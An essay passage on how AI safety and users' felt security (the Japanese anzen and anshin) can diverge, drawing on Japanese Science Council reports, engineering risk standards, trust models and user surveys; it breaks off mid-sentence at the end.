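# Why making AI feel reassuring and making it safe can come apart

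## What being safe and feeling safe mean

A system is safe when it has no intolerable risk. Someone has to set the tolerable level of risk, but whether the system meets it is a fact about the system. Felt security is a person's freedom from worry about the system. Safety and felt security often go together, since people tend to worry about dangerous things, but either can occur without the other. An artificial intelligence (AI) system, like a staircase or a medicine, can therefore be safe or unsafe and can feel safe or unsafe, which gives four combinations.

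| | Everyday example | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe and reassuring | A sound staircase with a handrail, in one's own home | A spelling checker whose every suggestion the writer sees and can refuse |
| Safe but worrying | A permitted food additive, far below any harmful dose | A program that picks out X-rays for a second look, in a hospital where doctors still read every image but patients dislike the idea of AI |
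| Unsafe but reassuring | A smoke alarm on the ceiling with a dead battery | A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine in a calm, fluent answer |
| Unsafe and worrying | A ladder with a cracked rung | A program that pays a firm's bills unsupervised and has already sent two payments to the wrong people |

Reassurance is anything that makes people feel safer, whether or not it lowers their risk. The same reassurance can help or harm, depending on how safe the system is. It relieves patients who dislike the X-ray program of a worry that was doing them no good, but it also removes the doubt that might have led the person reading the chatbot's answer to check the packet.

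Surveys show such mismatches too. The Science Council of Japan's 2005 report on how to connect safety with felt security, *安全で安心な世界と社会の構築に向けて*, compared crime with the fear of crime, using a 2000 survey of 33 countries. Only 1.2% of Japanese respondents had suffered a break-in or an attempted one, among the lowest rates in the survey, yet 34% thought a break-in might happen to them within the month, among the highest. The council cautioned that the relationship between fear and victimisation is not necessarily simple. Worried people also lock their doors, so fear may explain part of the low burglary rate.

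The council also gave the example of food additives and pesticide residues, which regularly rank near the top of Japanese consumers' worries about food despite strict limits and a long record without actual harm to health. Car accidents, by contrast, happen all the time, but people accept them because cars are useful and because familiar risks worry people less than unknown ones.

### Anzen and anshin

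Japanese has separate words for being safe, *anzen* (安全), and feeling safe, *anshin* (安心), whose second character means heart or mind. The Science Council defined *anzen* as the absence of any prospect of danger or harm when viewed objectively, and *anshin* as a state of mind without anxiety.

Anshin has no exact English equivalent, and translators have disagreed about the best substitute. One choice is "security", whose Latin roots are close to anshin in meaning. An earlier Science Council report, *安全で安心なヒューマン・ライフへの道* (2003), traces the word to *se* and *cura*, "without care". But in modern English "security" mostly means protection against an enemy or a thief. According to the same report, German and Chinese each use one word for both safety and security (*Sicherheit* and 安全).

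*An Approach to Social Assurance for Human Security* (Nakayachi, 2004) translates anshin as "assurance". In engineering, that word already means checking a product, which may cause anshin but is not the feeling itself. *Correspondence between the Subject of Safety and the Subject of Anshin* (Inutsuka and Saruwatari, 2015), a survey of railway users, uses "peace of mind". This is probably closest to everyday usage, but it can describe a person's whole mood as easily as their attitude to one train. "Reassurance" is no better, because it names what produces the feeling.

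The translations of anshin reflect slightly different ideas of what it is. Nakayachi defined anzen as an objectively low-risk situation and anshin as a subjectively low-risk one, which makes anshin a kind of estimate. Inutsuka and Saruwatari assumed that anxiety explains anshin, which makes it closer to an emotion. A passenger can judge flying to be very low in risk and still feel anxious on the plane. Perceived risk, meaning how risky people judge a hazard to be when asked, is therefore separate from felt security, even if the two often move together. Railway companies work on both safety and anshin, but Inutsuka and Saruwatari called the relationship between them "not obvious".

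The town-planning text *安全・安心のまちづくり* (Kodama and Koide, 2004) draws a more practical contrast between safety, which involves objective indicators and limited demands, and felt security, which involves subjective indicators and unlimited demands. A builder can finish making a bridge safe to a given standard, but there is no point at which everyone has to stop worrying about it.

### How the pair entered Japanese policy

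The two words reached national policy together through science planning. In December 2000 the government's advisory Council for Science and Technology set out three goals for the country in the early twenty-first century, in *諮問第２６号「科学技術基本計画について」に対する答申* (2000). The third was a country where people could live in felt security, safety and comfort. On 30 March 2001 the government adopted its Second Science and Technology Basic Plan, for 2001 to 2005, which used "high quality" instead of "comfort". The education and science ministry, MEXT, published an unofficial English version, *The Science and Technology Basic Plan (2001-2005)* (2003), which gives the goal as "a safe, secure nation where people enjoy a high quality of life".

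The plan gave this phrase a very wide meaning. In the passage reproduced in *第2期科学技術基本計画の抜粋（『安全』に係る部分）*, a set of extracts on safety from Japan's Cabinet Office, such a country would treat and prevent disease far better as its population aged. It would also minimize damage from natural and man-made disasters, keep its food and energy supplies steady, reconcile industry with the environment and maintain stable relations abroad. Nearly all of these goals concern anzen (safety). Anshin (peace of mind) appears only at the end, as the spirit in which people would live, and the passage does not distinguish between the two words.

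The task of distinguishing being safe (anzen) from feeling safe (anshin) went to a panel that MEXT set up in April 2003 to advise on science policy for a safe and secure society. Its thirteen members included executives from Hitachi, NEC and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the director of the national police science institute, and professors of medicine, engineering and law. The meaning of the two terms was the first item on the agenda when they first met on 16 April 2003, and they discussed it again at each of the next two meetings. Their interim report, MEXT's *安全・安心な社会の構築に資する科学技術政策に関する懇談会 中間報告*, came out that September.

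The report describes a country where people had long been fairly safe without thinking hard about it, but no longer could be. Its reasons include international terrorism, rising crime and SARS, the respiratory disease that had spread earlier that year. It also cites a government survey that asked people to rate 60 aspects of daily life. The ten they rated most important all concerned safety or feeling secure.

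The final report followed in April 2004. A slide deck from the ministry MEXT that summarises it, *文部科学省における安全・安心な社会の構築に資する科学技術政策に関する取組み*, includes a poll in which 68% of respondents agreed, at least somewhat, that everyday and national safety required a high level of science and technology. The government then built a strategy on the panel's priorities. According to *リスクを軽減する技術開発の動向*, by the public-sector union Jichirō, the strategy appeared in June 2006 with a title that mentions only anzen, not anshin. Anshin may have been left out because it is easier to commission research on sensors and vaccines than on people's peace of mind.

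Public use of the pair also grew in these years. Karima (2008), in *「安全・安心」等の用語使用の動向と安全教育のあり方について*, searched three major newspapers, the *Asahi*, *Yomiuri* and *Mainichi*, and book titles in the National Diet Library's database and elsewhere. Terms such as "anzen, anshin" became markedly more common in both the newspapers and the book titles from 2002 to 2004. The panel first met in 2003, so it probably did not start the trend, though its reports may have helped sustain it. Alarm at the events the panel listed seems a better explanation, but word counts cannot establish the cause.

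### The panel's definitions and its five conditions

The panel defined safety as an objective judgement that people and their community have suffered no injury, and that the property of individuals, organisations and the public has suffered no damage. Property includes intangible things, so the theft of a file can count as damage. This definition still requires someone to judge, and critics object that safety is then a value judgement, because it depends on how much risk people ought to tolerate.

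The members were less definite about felt security. They held that it depends heavily on the individual's subjective judgement, and they recorded several views of it instead of settling on one. One view was that people feel secure when they believe events will not depart far from what they would predict from knowledge and experience. Another was that people feel secure when they believe that nothing unexpected will happen, and that they could accept it if something did.

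These views tie anshin to predictability as well as to harm, which the phrase "free from worry" does not convey. A driver who has used the same road for twenty years has anshin there, regardless of how many accidents happen on it. If a developer changes an AI system's behaviour overnight, the change could disturb users' anshin without making the system any more dangerous.

From the two definitions the panel arrived at five conditions for a safe and secure society:

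1. It reduces risk to a level that society accepts, and keeps functioning when something does go wrong.
2. It responds flexibly to threats that nobody foresaw, and cooperates with other countries in doing so.
3. Its individual members know about safety and play their own part in it.
4. It maintains an agreed level of safety, and trust between the public and the organisations responsible turns that safety into felt security.
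5. It weighs the good and bad effects of safety measures and decides rationally how far to go.

The fifth condition reflects the panel's view that more safety can require giving up convenience, money, freedom of action and privacy. The fourth is the only one that connects the two words. The members reasoned that people who did not trust an organisation could remain worried even if it made something safe and repeatedly told them so. But they also warned that complete freedom from worry encourages carelessness.

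The first half of the fourth condition, maintaining an agreed level of safety, is easy to overlook. Trust can make people feel safe whether or not that level is maintained. When it isn't, they feel safer than they are, like people relying on the smoke alarm with the dead battery. The ministry's slides on the final report shorten the condition to a real sense of anshin in addition to safety. This version leaves out trust, so it doesn't explain how a society is supposed to get from safety to anshin.

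### Risk, explanations and certificates

Talk of lowering risk needs a measure of it. The usual one, which the Science Council also gives, multiplies how bad a harm is by how likely it is:

risk = severity × probability

Suppose an AI assistant answers questions about medicines. Once in 10,000 answers, it makes a dose error that puts the reader in hospital for 20 days. The risk from this error is 20 × 1/10,000, or 0.002 days lost per answer. Once in 100 answers, it recommends a needless precaution that wastes half a day, so the risk is 0.5 × 1/100, or 0.005 days per answer. By this measure, the needless precautions are the bigger problem, although hardly anyone would find them more frightening. Many people would also say that 20 days in hospital are worse than 40 readers each wasting half a day. Multiplying severity by probability doesn't reflect that view unless the severity figure already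 does.

The developer can lower the risk by making either error rarer or less harmful. Halving the rate of dose errors saves 1,000 days per million answers. Adding a line to every answer about how seriously the company takes safety doesn't change how likely or how harmful the errors are, unless readers relax and stop checking. More of the wrong doses then put people in hospital, and the risk goes up.

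AI assurance means testing, auditing, documenting and certifying an AI system to justify claims about it. A certificate is a third party's statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. An explanation describes how a system works or why it produced a particular output, such as by listing the symptoms that led a program to suggest a diagnosis. Either can lower risk. A doctor may see from the explanation that the program has misread the patient's age, and a developer may have to fix a fault before the certifier will approve the product. But an explanation doesn't lower risk if nobody uses it to catch an error, and neither does a certificate if the product needed no changes to pass. Both may still make people feel better about the system.

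## Safety as a judgement about acceptable risk

The idea that a system is safe when it has no intolerable risk comes from engineering standards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers usually call Guide 51, defines safety this way. It defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which both publish standards, wrote the guide to help their committees write about hazards.

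A safe product can still hurt someone under this definition. ISO and IEC warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, so they advise committees to avoid the word where it adds nothing. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", and "slip resistant floor-covering" to "safe floor-covering". These names describe what the product does without implying that nothing will go wrong.

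### Who decides what is tolerable

Guide 51 gives no figure for tolerable risk but lists what should influence the choice: society's values, what the product has to do, what it costs, and a balance between absolute safety and what engineers can achieve. The committee that writes a standard or the manufacturer that follows it then assesses the risk. ISO and IEC also want the tolerable level reviewed when new technology makes further improvement affordable. An unchanged product can therefore stop being safe if the tolerable level of risk is lowered.

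*安全・安心な社会構築への安全工学の果たすべき役割* (Science Council of Japan, 2005) gives examples of how the limit of acceptable risk varies. Workplace risks that Japan allowed just after the Second World War might be unacceptable now. People also apply different limits to an adventurer who chooses danger, a driver who controls the car, and a train passenger who leaves the driving to a professional.

In its 2017 report on safety goals, *工学システムに対する社会安全目標の基本と各分野への適用*, the council proposed that operators and society agree on an upper limit for risk. Experts would report the actual risk, the state would publish guidelines, and citizens would think about which risks they accept. But three years later the council conceded that there was no established method for reaching such an agreement.

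### The argument that safety is subjective too

That concession appears in the council's 2020 report on felt security, *工学システムに対する安心感と社会*, which also contains an argument that being safe and feeling safe are much the same kind of thing:

1. Every working system carries some risk, so calling one safe requires a threshold between tolerable and intolerable risk.
2. People choose the threshold. They can consult statistics and compare other industries, but they also rely on their values.
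3. A judgement that something is safe therefore has a subjective part, as felt security does.
4. So safety and felt security differ only in how much of each is objective and how much subjective.

The council presented this as one view among several. Another was that judgements of safety concern the system and the competence of its operators, while felt security can also reflect trust in the institutions behind them.

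Values also enter before anyone sets a threshold. The safety engineers noted in 2005 that rating the severity of a harm is partly subjective. In *社会安全学構築のための安全関連概念の再検討*, Emiko Kanoshima of Kansai University defines an undertaking as safe if it achieves its aim and causes no other trouble. People who disagree about the aim may then disagree about what counts as trouble, even before they rate its severity. For example, villagers who never wanted a dam will call their flooded fields a harm, while city residents who drink the water may call them part of the plan.

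### Rating a catastrophe

Engineers often record such choices in a risk matrix, a grid that rates every combination of severity and frequency. The invented example below uses ratings like those in the council's 2020 report, where 2 means tolerable, 3 unacceptable and 4 wholly unacceptable. In the example, 1 means negligible.

| | Minor harm | Moderate harm | Serious harm | Catastrophic harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
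| Almost never | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2, or 4? |
| Unlikely | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2, or 4? |
| Infrequent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3, or 4? |
| Frequent | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The council's members discussed whether a catastrophic harm should get a 4 even when it is very unlikely. They concluded that users of the matrix may decide this according to their own values. The only condition is that the rating never falls as a harm becomes more severe or more frequent. Anyone who puts a 4 in the top right-hand cell must therefore put a 4 in every cell below it.

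In the council's account, that choice means not designing, building or using any system that could cause the catastrophe, however improbable. Adding a second backup pump doesn't help, because it only lowers the probability, and every rating in the catastrophe's column is 4. The designer has to make the worst outcome less severe, for instance by storing far less of a toxic chemical on the site, or abandon the project.

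Multiplying severity by probability cannot produce this rule. A one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing 10,000 people and a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing one person both give 0.00001 expected deaths a year. A designer can prohibit the first and allow the second only by giving catastrophes special weight. Guide 51 allows this by describing risk as a "combination" of probability and severity. According to the 2005 engineers, insurers may read that word as multiplication, but people who work on machines deliberately keep its meaning flexible.

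The rule becomes unworkable if "catastrophic" covers too much. The council pointed out in 2017 that a goal of zero probability for fatal accidents would stop almost every engineered system, since even a small mass or a little energy can kill. Yet the same report puts avoiding devastating harm ahead of economic rationality. A designer can satisfy both points by reserving the top severity rating for harms far worse than a single death, such as those from which a society could not recover.

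### Two thresholds instead of one

The council's own scheme uses two thresholds to divide risk into three zones. No benefit can justify a risk above criterion A, although the diagram in the 2020 report allows for special circumstances. Below criterion B, further improvement is unnecessary and the money would do more good elsewhere. Between the two thresholds, the operator should make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In 2020 the council added a description of how people feel in each zone.

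| Level of risk | What the operator should do | Who feels secure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above A | Not run the system | Most people do not |
| Between A and B | Keep reducing the risk, weighing benefits, costs and alternatives | Some people do not |
| Below B | Nothing further | Nearly everyone does |

For systems that expose the general public to risk, the council had suggested setting criterion A at a yearly risk of death between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 for each person, and criterion B at a lifetime risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. If a system exposed a million people, and each lived for 100 years, as the council assumes, A would correspond to between 100 and 1,000 deaths a year, and B to between one death every ten years and one every hundred.

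The two criteria are therefore at least a factor of 1,000 apart. Within that range, the amount of risk alone does not determine whether a system is safe. Two machines could be equally dangerous, yet only one might be tolerable because the other has a cheap, safer substitute.

The committee filled in the column on feelings by its own reasoning, without surveying anyone. It placed uneasy air passengers in the middle zone, and added that frequent flyers may come to feel secure without making a judgement about safety. A few people cannot accept any risk above zero, even below B. Some people feel secure above A because they lack information or have made a mistake.

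### Being wrong about a fixed threshold

Some people mistakenly feel secure above A, and they can be mistaken only if the system's position relative to A is independent of how they feel. This is a problem for the claim that safety and felt security differ only in their proportions. Safety works like an exam with a pass mark. Examiners choose the mark, and may choose it badly, but a candidate who scored below it has failed even if everyone expected a pass. IEC's vocabulary for electrical energy storage has engineers define intolerable risk case by case. A system is then in a safe state if no conditions that might lead to such a risk can occur, and in an unsafe state otherwise.

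Suppose a regulator allows a machine to kill at most one user in 10,000 each year. If it actually kills one in 1,000, a user who feels secure because they believe it kills one in 100,000 is wrong about its safety. Now suppose the machine does kill only one in 100,000, and another user knows this but would accept no more than one in a million. This user is worried but not wrong about the machine. Better information could correct the first user, but the second needs a safer machine or a good argument for accepting the regulator's limit.

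The argument in the 2020 report that safety depends on values is right. People use their values to choose the limit on acceptable risk, but this does not make a system's safety depend on how its user feels.

Judging safety by acceptable risk requires a limit that people actually apply, and even nuclear power has lacked one. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission drafted safety goals in 2003. Shin-etsu Sugawara's *安全目標の設定と活用に関するこれまでの経緯* (2016) reports that their place in regulation remained unclear and that regulators and industry made little use of them. Comparing a reactor with the draft figures therefore did not settle whether Japan regarded it as safe.

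ISO and IEC caution that few or no accidents do not necessarily imply a low risk. A reckless driver who gets home unhurt, for example, has still taken an intolerable risk. Kanoshima similarly distinguishes forecasts from results, since people can confirm after a journey that it ended without harm but can only estimate beforehand how likely that is.

### Scientific experts and sentimental laypeople

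Because people can be wrong about safety, one might conclude that experts know the risk and the public only has feelings about it. Japanese officials took roughly this view after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, when shoppers avoided the prefecture's farm produce. The officials considered the food on sale safe, so they tried to relieve the remaining worry by teaching people about radiation.

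Some Japanese risk researchers reject this view, drawing on engineering, food safety and Fukushima. Scientists often understand a hazard incompletely, so their judgements also involve uncertainty and ambiguity. Laypeople may misunderstand the science, but they also consider livelihoods and their relationships with the people involved, which a radiation dose measurement leaves out. These researchers expect everyday cooperation among everyone concerned to help people feel secure more than teaching them the science would.

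The Science Council shares part of this criticism. It doubts that correct knowledge is enough to make people feel secure, because people who know the same facts can still value different things. Its engineers also admit to strong feelings of their own. They describe a coastal engineer who arrives at a beautiful beach and thinks first of tsunamis, and a chemical plant engineer who sees a child with a balloon and waits for it to burst.

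Experts can also be wrong about which systems are safe. In 2005 the council's safety engineers suggested that nuclear power in Japan might be something safe that people still worried about. The Fukushima accident, less than six years later, made it a poor example of needless public worry, though one accident does not prove that the earlier estimate of risk was wrong. Experts usually have better evidence about how probable an accident is, but their training gives them no special authority to decide what probability other people should have to accept.

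### When neither the risk nor the limit is agreed

Many everyday AI errors can still be compared with a limit. Testers can count how often a chatbot gives the wrong drug dose, and a regulator can set a maximum rate. This comparison is much harder for the worst harms people fear from advanced AI, such as a system that escapes human control and causes a disaster. Researchers disagree widely about how probable such a disaster is, and no society has agreed on what level of risk is acceptable.

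Past performance is limited evidence that a system's risk is acceptably low. If a system has run for *n* years without a failure, and its yearly chance of failure is constant, a tester can rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 years would take roughly 30,000 years of operation without a failure. If the developer replaces the model every few months, the record of earlier models may also not apply to the current one.

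The Science Council's August 2020 recommendation, *工学システムの社会安全目標の新体系*, names AI as a field where regulation cannot fully anticipate new safety problems. When technology moves too fast for outside bodies to set standards, the council wants developers to assess safety before release, using the best knowledge available, and third parties to follow soon afterwards. The recommendation also forbids omitting a risk because it is hard to quantify, but the council's 2017 report forbids using poor-quality risk estimates. Developers who follow both rules would have to list a possible catastrophe and say they have no usable figure for it.

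People can sometimes agree on whether a system is safe without agreeing on the figures. Suppose credible estimates of the chance of a disaster range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, and the limits people defend range from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Every estimate is above every limit, so everyone should judge the system unsafe. If someone defends a limit of 1 in 100, the ranges overlap, and the judgement depends on which estimate and limit a person accepts.

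The risk matrix allows every catastrophe to be marked as unacceptable, however unlikely, which would remove the need to estimate its probability. People would then disagree about whether the system could cause the catastrophe at all. Those who would accept a tiny chance of disaster in return for large medical benefits would also reject the rule.

How an AI system would behave in a given situation does not depend on how confident its users feel, so they can be wrong about the danger before anyone can show that they are. Engineers may also be able to show that one version is less dangerous than another without knowing the exact risk of either. But the less dangerous version is not necessarily safe. A developer who calls it safe is making one claim about the probability of disaster and another about how much of that risk other people should accept, and needs to defend both.

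## Felt security and its dependence on trust

The Science Council of Japan has proposed a formula for how safety turns into felt security. The engineers behind the council's 2020 report on the subject assumed that:

felt security = safety × trust

The maker or operator makes a system safe, and users decide how far to trust the people who vouch for it. A safe system therefore won't reassure anyone who distrusts its operator. The formula comes from an introductory textbook by the safety engineer Masao Mukaidono, who sat on the committee.

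The council gave no units, but its comments imply that complete felt security would score 1. Suppose that safety and trust also run from 0 to 1, and compare two invented systems:

| System | Safety | Trust | Felt security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pill-sorting machine from an unknown maker | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A popular chatbot that answers medical questions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| The same chatbot after an advertising campaign | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

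Users' felt security is 0.45 for both the machine and the chatbot, so the two cannot be distinguished by felt security alone, although one is much safer. The campaign makes the chatbot more reassuring than the machine without preventing any wrong answers.

The formula can also give a developer who cares only about reassurance a reason to improve the chatbot instead of advertising it. Adding 0.1 to users' trust in the chatbot raises felt security by 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, while adding 0.1 to its safety raises felt security by 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. But advertising might be far cheaper, and users might not notice that the answers had improved.

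### Whom and what people trust

The council listed four objects of trust:

1. institutions and organisations
2. science, technology and experts
3. one's own knowledge
4. collective knowledge, meaning what other people know

A patient starting a new medicine, for example, may rely on the regulator, on pharmacology, on their own reading of the leaflet and on what friends say. These can conflict. The patient might trust the regulator at 0.9 but their own understanding at 0.2. Averaging the two gives 0.55, while multiplying them gives 0.18. The council does not explain how to combine the four kinds of trust into the single number in its formula.

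For large public systems, the council further divided institutions into the operator, the local government, the ministries that promote the technology and the authorities that oversee its safety. People expect government to settle disputes, but a ministry that wants a reactor built is a party to the dispute. The council thought this made it hard to raise trust in government.

Researchers also disagree about why people trust an organisation. Hajime Akatsuka's 2023 review of felt security in a society full of risks, *「リスク社会における安心」の整理*, compares two theories. In the older one, people trust organisations that seem competent and honest, while in the other they trust those that seem to share their view of what matters. Studies by the psychologist Kazuya Nakayachi and a colleague suggest that shared values matter more when people are deeply involved in an issue.

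If so, an organisation can lose people's trust without becoming less competent. Fumiaki Inutsuka's railway safety paper *社会の価値を踏まえた安全対策に関する一考察*, written at the East Japan Railway Company (JR East), applies the two theories to train passengers. Most passengers pay little attention to safety in ordinary times, so they judge the company by its apparent skill and honesty. After a serious accident they pay more attention and start to ask whether the company's priorities match their own, and by then a record of technical excellence may not help much.

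### Why supplying facts often fails

The council doubts the knowledge-deficit model, its name for the view that correct knowledge is enough to make people feel secure. Takimoto and Jo (2016) report a similar lesson in *「安全」と「安心」に関する一考察*. Takimoto learned from working on safety assessments that telling people something was safe did not make them feel anshin (felt security).

Distrust can also stop people from accepting the facts. After mad cow disease reached Japan, the agriculture ministry tried to regain public trust by citing reports from foreign research institutes. According to Akatsuka's review, trust did not recover as the ministry had hoped. A shopper who thinks the ministry puts farmers first can suspect it of choosing the reports that suit farmers.

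The council's 2020 report compares this problem to a breakdown of trust between parent and child. In the childcare advice it cites, the parent first stops contradicting and advising the child, then does whatever the child asks, as far as possible. The child listens to advice again only after trust has slowly returned. The analogy explains why a correct explanation can come too early, but it is a risky model for a company. A company that gave customers everything they asked for might regain their trust without fixing a fault that none of them knew about.

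Practical help can reassure people when statistics don't. In 2018, an earthquake cut off power across the northern island of Hokkaido and disrupted much of its water, transport and communications. Most shops closed, but the island's largest convenience-store chain kept 95% of its stores open, over 1,000 in all. Staff powered the tills from cars, using equipment the chain had prepared, and cooked hot food on gas. The council concluded that people can feel surprisingly secure in an emergency once they see how they will get through it. This reassurance had a sound basis, because the open stores also reduced the harm from the blackout.

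### Feeling secure without good grounds

The formula fails most clearly when a system is dangerous. If safety is 0, felt security must also be 0, however much people trust the system, yet people often feel secure in real danger. In *Study of Social Technology for Safety and Reassurance from Tsunami Disaster*, Katada, Kuwasawa and colleagues (2004) surveyed residents about evacuation after an earthquake on 26 May 2003 off Miyagi, in north-eastern Japan, where a tsunami devastated the coast in 2011. They argued that many citizens feel too secure about natural hazards, partly because of normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that things will go on as usual.

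The council recognized this kind of mistake and read its formula as a warning against trusting an unsafe system too much and feeling too secure about it. That warning is about how secure people should feel, whereas the claim that people who distrust an operator will stay worried is about how they actually feel. One equation can express both only if people always feel as secure as they should.

Distinguishing *anshin* from *anshinkan* (安心感), the feeling of *anshin*, removes part of the difficulty. The committee provisionally defined *anshin* as being able to believe that a system is safe when it really is safe. People can believe this because they understand the system, or because they trust the explanation or whoever gives it. *Anshinkan* is a sensation that depends on each person's own standards. A passenger who judges the risk of flying to be very low but feels anxious on the plane has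 *anshin* without *anshinkan*.

By these definitions, a family that doesn't know its smoke alarm battery is dead has *anshinkan* but not *anshin*. The formula then makes more sense, because an unsafe system cannot produce *anshin* as the committee defines it. But the formula no longer describes felt security in the usual sense of freedom from worry, since the family isn't worried.

The council called some felt security irrational. People may feel secure because they know little about a risk, or because they don't care and accept the prevailing opinion. The council worried that this could harm society, and admitted that engineers might share the blame because, for many systems, they may never have properly explained what they knew or didn't know.

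Kikkawa, Shirato and colleagues (2003) argued in *The Pursuit of Informed Reassurance ('An-shin' in Society) and Technological Safety ('An-zen')* that informed reassurance is the desirable kind. Its opposite is reassurance that depends on ignorance, since people don't worry about a danger they have never heard of. The council's example is an old maxim of Japanese government that rulers should not let the people know.

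The Science Council of Japan's *Fostering a Sense of Reassurance in Engineering Systems* (2023) sorted feelings of security and anxiety by the evidence behind them. Groundless security leads people to overlook risks, and groundless anxiety makes them fear things needlessly. Whether a feeling has grounds is separate from whether the system is safe. Someone who picks a medicine because they like the packet has no grounds for feeling secure, even if the medicine is excellent.

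The 2023 opinion adds that security and anxiety both tend to spread from person to person, which is a problem for trust in collective knowledge. If every user of a chatbot relaxes because the others seem relaxed, they can all feel secure although none of them has checked anything. The council wants people to ask themselves whether their reassurance has a rational basis. That is good advice, but people who lack knowledge may not notice what they are missing, so deciding whether a system deserves trust also requires testing the system and those who vouch for it.

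### Anshin that makes trust unnecessary

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi used the word anshin in almost the opposite way to the council, whose formula makes anshin depend on trust. For Yamagishi, people with anshin do not need trust. According to Akatsuka's review, this usage often came up in discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

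Suppose two traders exchange goods by post. If both are honest, they gain 3 each, and if both cheat, they gain 1 each. If one cheats an honest partner, the cheater gains 5 and the partner gains 0. Sending the goods takes trust, because the partner would gain more by sending nothing back.

Now suppose a court fines every cheat 3. Cheating an honest partner brings 2, compared with 3 for being honest, and cheating another cheat brings −2, compared with 0. Honesty is now the better choice whatever the other trader does. Each trader can expect honest treatment even from someone they dislike, so long as that person can work out which choice brings more.

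Yamagishi called this expectation anshin. Fujihara, Murayama and Yamaguchi's *A user survey on the sense of security, Anshin* summarises it as the belief that there is no social uncertainty, meaning no chance of losing out through someone else's choices. English writers often call it "assurance", though not in the engineering sense. Yamagishi used "trust" only for expecting good treatment from people who could gain by treating you badly.

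Incentives are an attractive source of felt security because users don't have to judge anyone's character. But incentives mainly affect intentions. The fine gives a trader a reason to send the china, but it doesn't make the trader any better at packing it. Similarly, a heavy penalty for selling users' data gives an AI developer a good reason not to sell it, but even a careful developer can make a programming error that exposes the data. The council's idea of trust is broader than Yamagishi's because it includes confidence in people's skill and in the science they use.

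Akatsuka found no earlier work on how trust and anshin are connected, and suggested that one gradually turns into the other. People who trust those in charge of a risk think they probably won't come to harm. People who have anshin are sure that they won't. As they become less vulnerable to bad conduct, "probably won't" approaches "won't". Akatsuka proposed three steps towards this:

- Agree with the public on which harms matter most.
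- Decide what to do about them.
- Reliably do it, with outside auditors to confirm this.

Akatsuka offered the idea as an untested working hypothesis. He also accepted that complete anshin is impossible because nobody can remove all vulnerability. Yamagishi had argued for moving from a society that relies on anshin to one that relies on trust. In a closed village, everyone knows who has cheated and can refuse to deal with them. People who deal with strangers have less of this protection, so they need to be good at deciding whom to trust.

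### Asking computer users what reassures them

Yuko Murayama and her colleagues used factor analysis to look for the components of anshin in computer systems. This method finds groups of questionnaire items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. If people who rate attractive colours highly also rate attractive layout highly, a single underlying factor may explain both ratings. The researchers then choose a name for that factor.

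The number of factors varied between surveys. In *Exploratory survey on an Evaluation Model for a Sense of Security*, Hikage, Murayama and Hauser found three: trust and confidence, satisfaction with the interface, and an understanding of risks. A survey of about 400 university students found six. Software students based their anshin on knowledge and understanding. Students of other subjects relied more on what they liked and on confidence in the provider, but there were too few of them for a full analysis.

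In December 2007 the group turned to local government employees. They emailed 200 people, and 109 of them answered, 71 men and 38 women with an average age of about 39. Respondents rated 34 items from 1 to 7 according to how far each accounted for their anshin when they used an internet service privately. Fujihara and colleagues kept 28 items, which formed seven factors:

| Factor | What the items concern |
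| --- | --- |
| Security technology | Measures such as protecting personal data |
| Usability | How easy and pleasant the system is to use |
| Preference for interface | Liking its design, layout and colours |
| Knowledge | Understanding information technology and its risks |
| Intuitive impression | Habit, or liking the service for no specific reason |
| Assurance | Confidence in the provider's reputation and competence |
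| Action on a trouble | Guarantees, and help when something goes wrong |

Trust in the provider is therefore only one of seven components, though it also affects some of the others. For example, one security-technology item is that companies care about security, which few users can check. The last factor matches the lesson from the Hokkaido stores, since people also feel more secure when they expect help after a failure.

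The seven factors accounted for 73.13% of the variation in the survey answers, not in people's felt security. Respondents reported what they thought accounted for their anshin, and people are not always right about the causes of their feelings. A respondent may rate protection of personal data a 7, then feel secure on a website the next day because it looks professional. One item grouped under security technology, "I feel secure when I use the system/service", describes anshin itself rather than a cause of it.

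The group also compared 17 people who said they knew information security in detail, 50 with ordinary knowledge and 42 who knew little. They differed on only two factors, usability and intuitive impression, and those who knew least tended to judge a system's security by these. This is worrying because it costs much less to make a system pleasant than to make it secure, and a pleasant system may most easily reassure the people who are least able to notice that it isn't secure.

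Both differences were significant at the 5% level, but the group tested all seven factors. If the tests were independent and there were no real differences, at least one test would still be significant by chance about 30% of the time, and two or more about 4% of the time. The finding is therefore plausible but tentative. Fujihara and colleagues treated the survey as a pilot for a larger one and drew no firm conclusion from it.

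### Asking railway passengers

Railways are a good test of whether people feel more secure as a system gets safer, because railway companies count their accidents. Accidents at JR East fell to about a third of their 1987 level by 2009. But according to Inutsuka's paper, calls for anshin (a feeling of security) as well as safety had become common in recent years. Either passengers had not come to feel more secure as accidents fell, or something other than accidents was worrying them.

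A questionnaire for railway users supported the second explanation. Some of the users' anxiety was about safety, but some was about whether the railway would meet their expectations. Inutsuka and Saruwatari, who ran the questionnaire, concluded that there are two ideas of anshin, and that a railway company has to decide which one it means. Better brakes, for example, would not reassure a passenger who is worried about missing a job interview.

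An earlier questionnaire, from the 2010 financial year, shows how much the wording of a question can affect the answers. Researchers asked rail users in the Kanto, Kinki and Tohoku regions about needs that included safety, punctuality, service and protection from crime. Preventing collisions and derailments ranked highest when people were asked whether they wanted each need met, but lower when they were asked whether they wanted improvement.

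Inutsuka took this to mean that passengers value safety highly but don't strongly want more of it than they already have. The result is only suggestive, because he had not finished the analysis and gave no sample size. The passengers also answered during a quiet period, and might have answered differently the week after a derailment. Still, the result counts against the common complaint that the Japanese public will accept nothing less than zero risk.

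Inutsuka proposed a multiplication of his own, with the operator's responsibility in place of trust:

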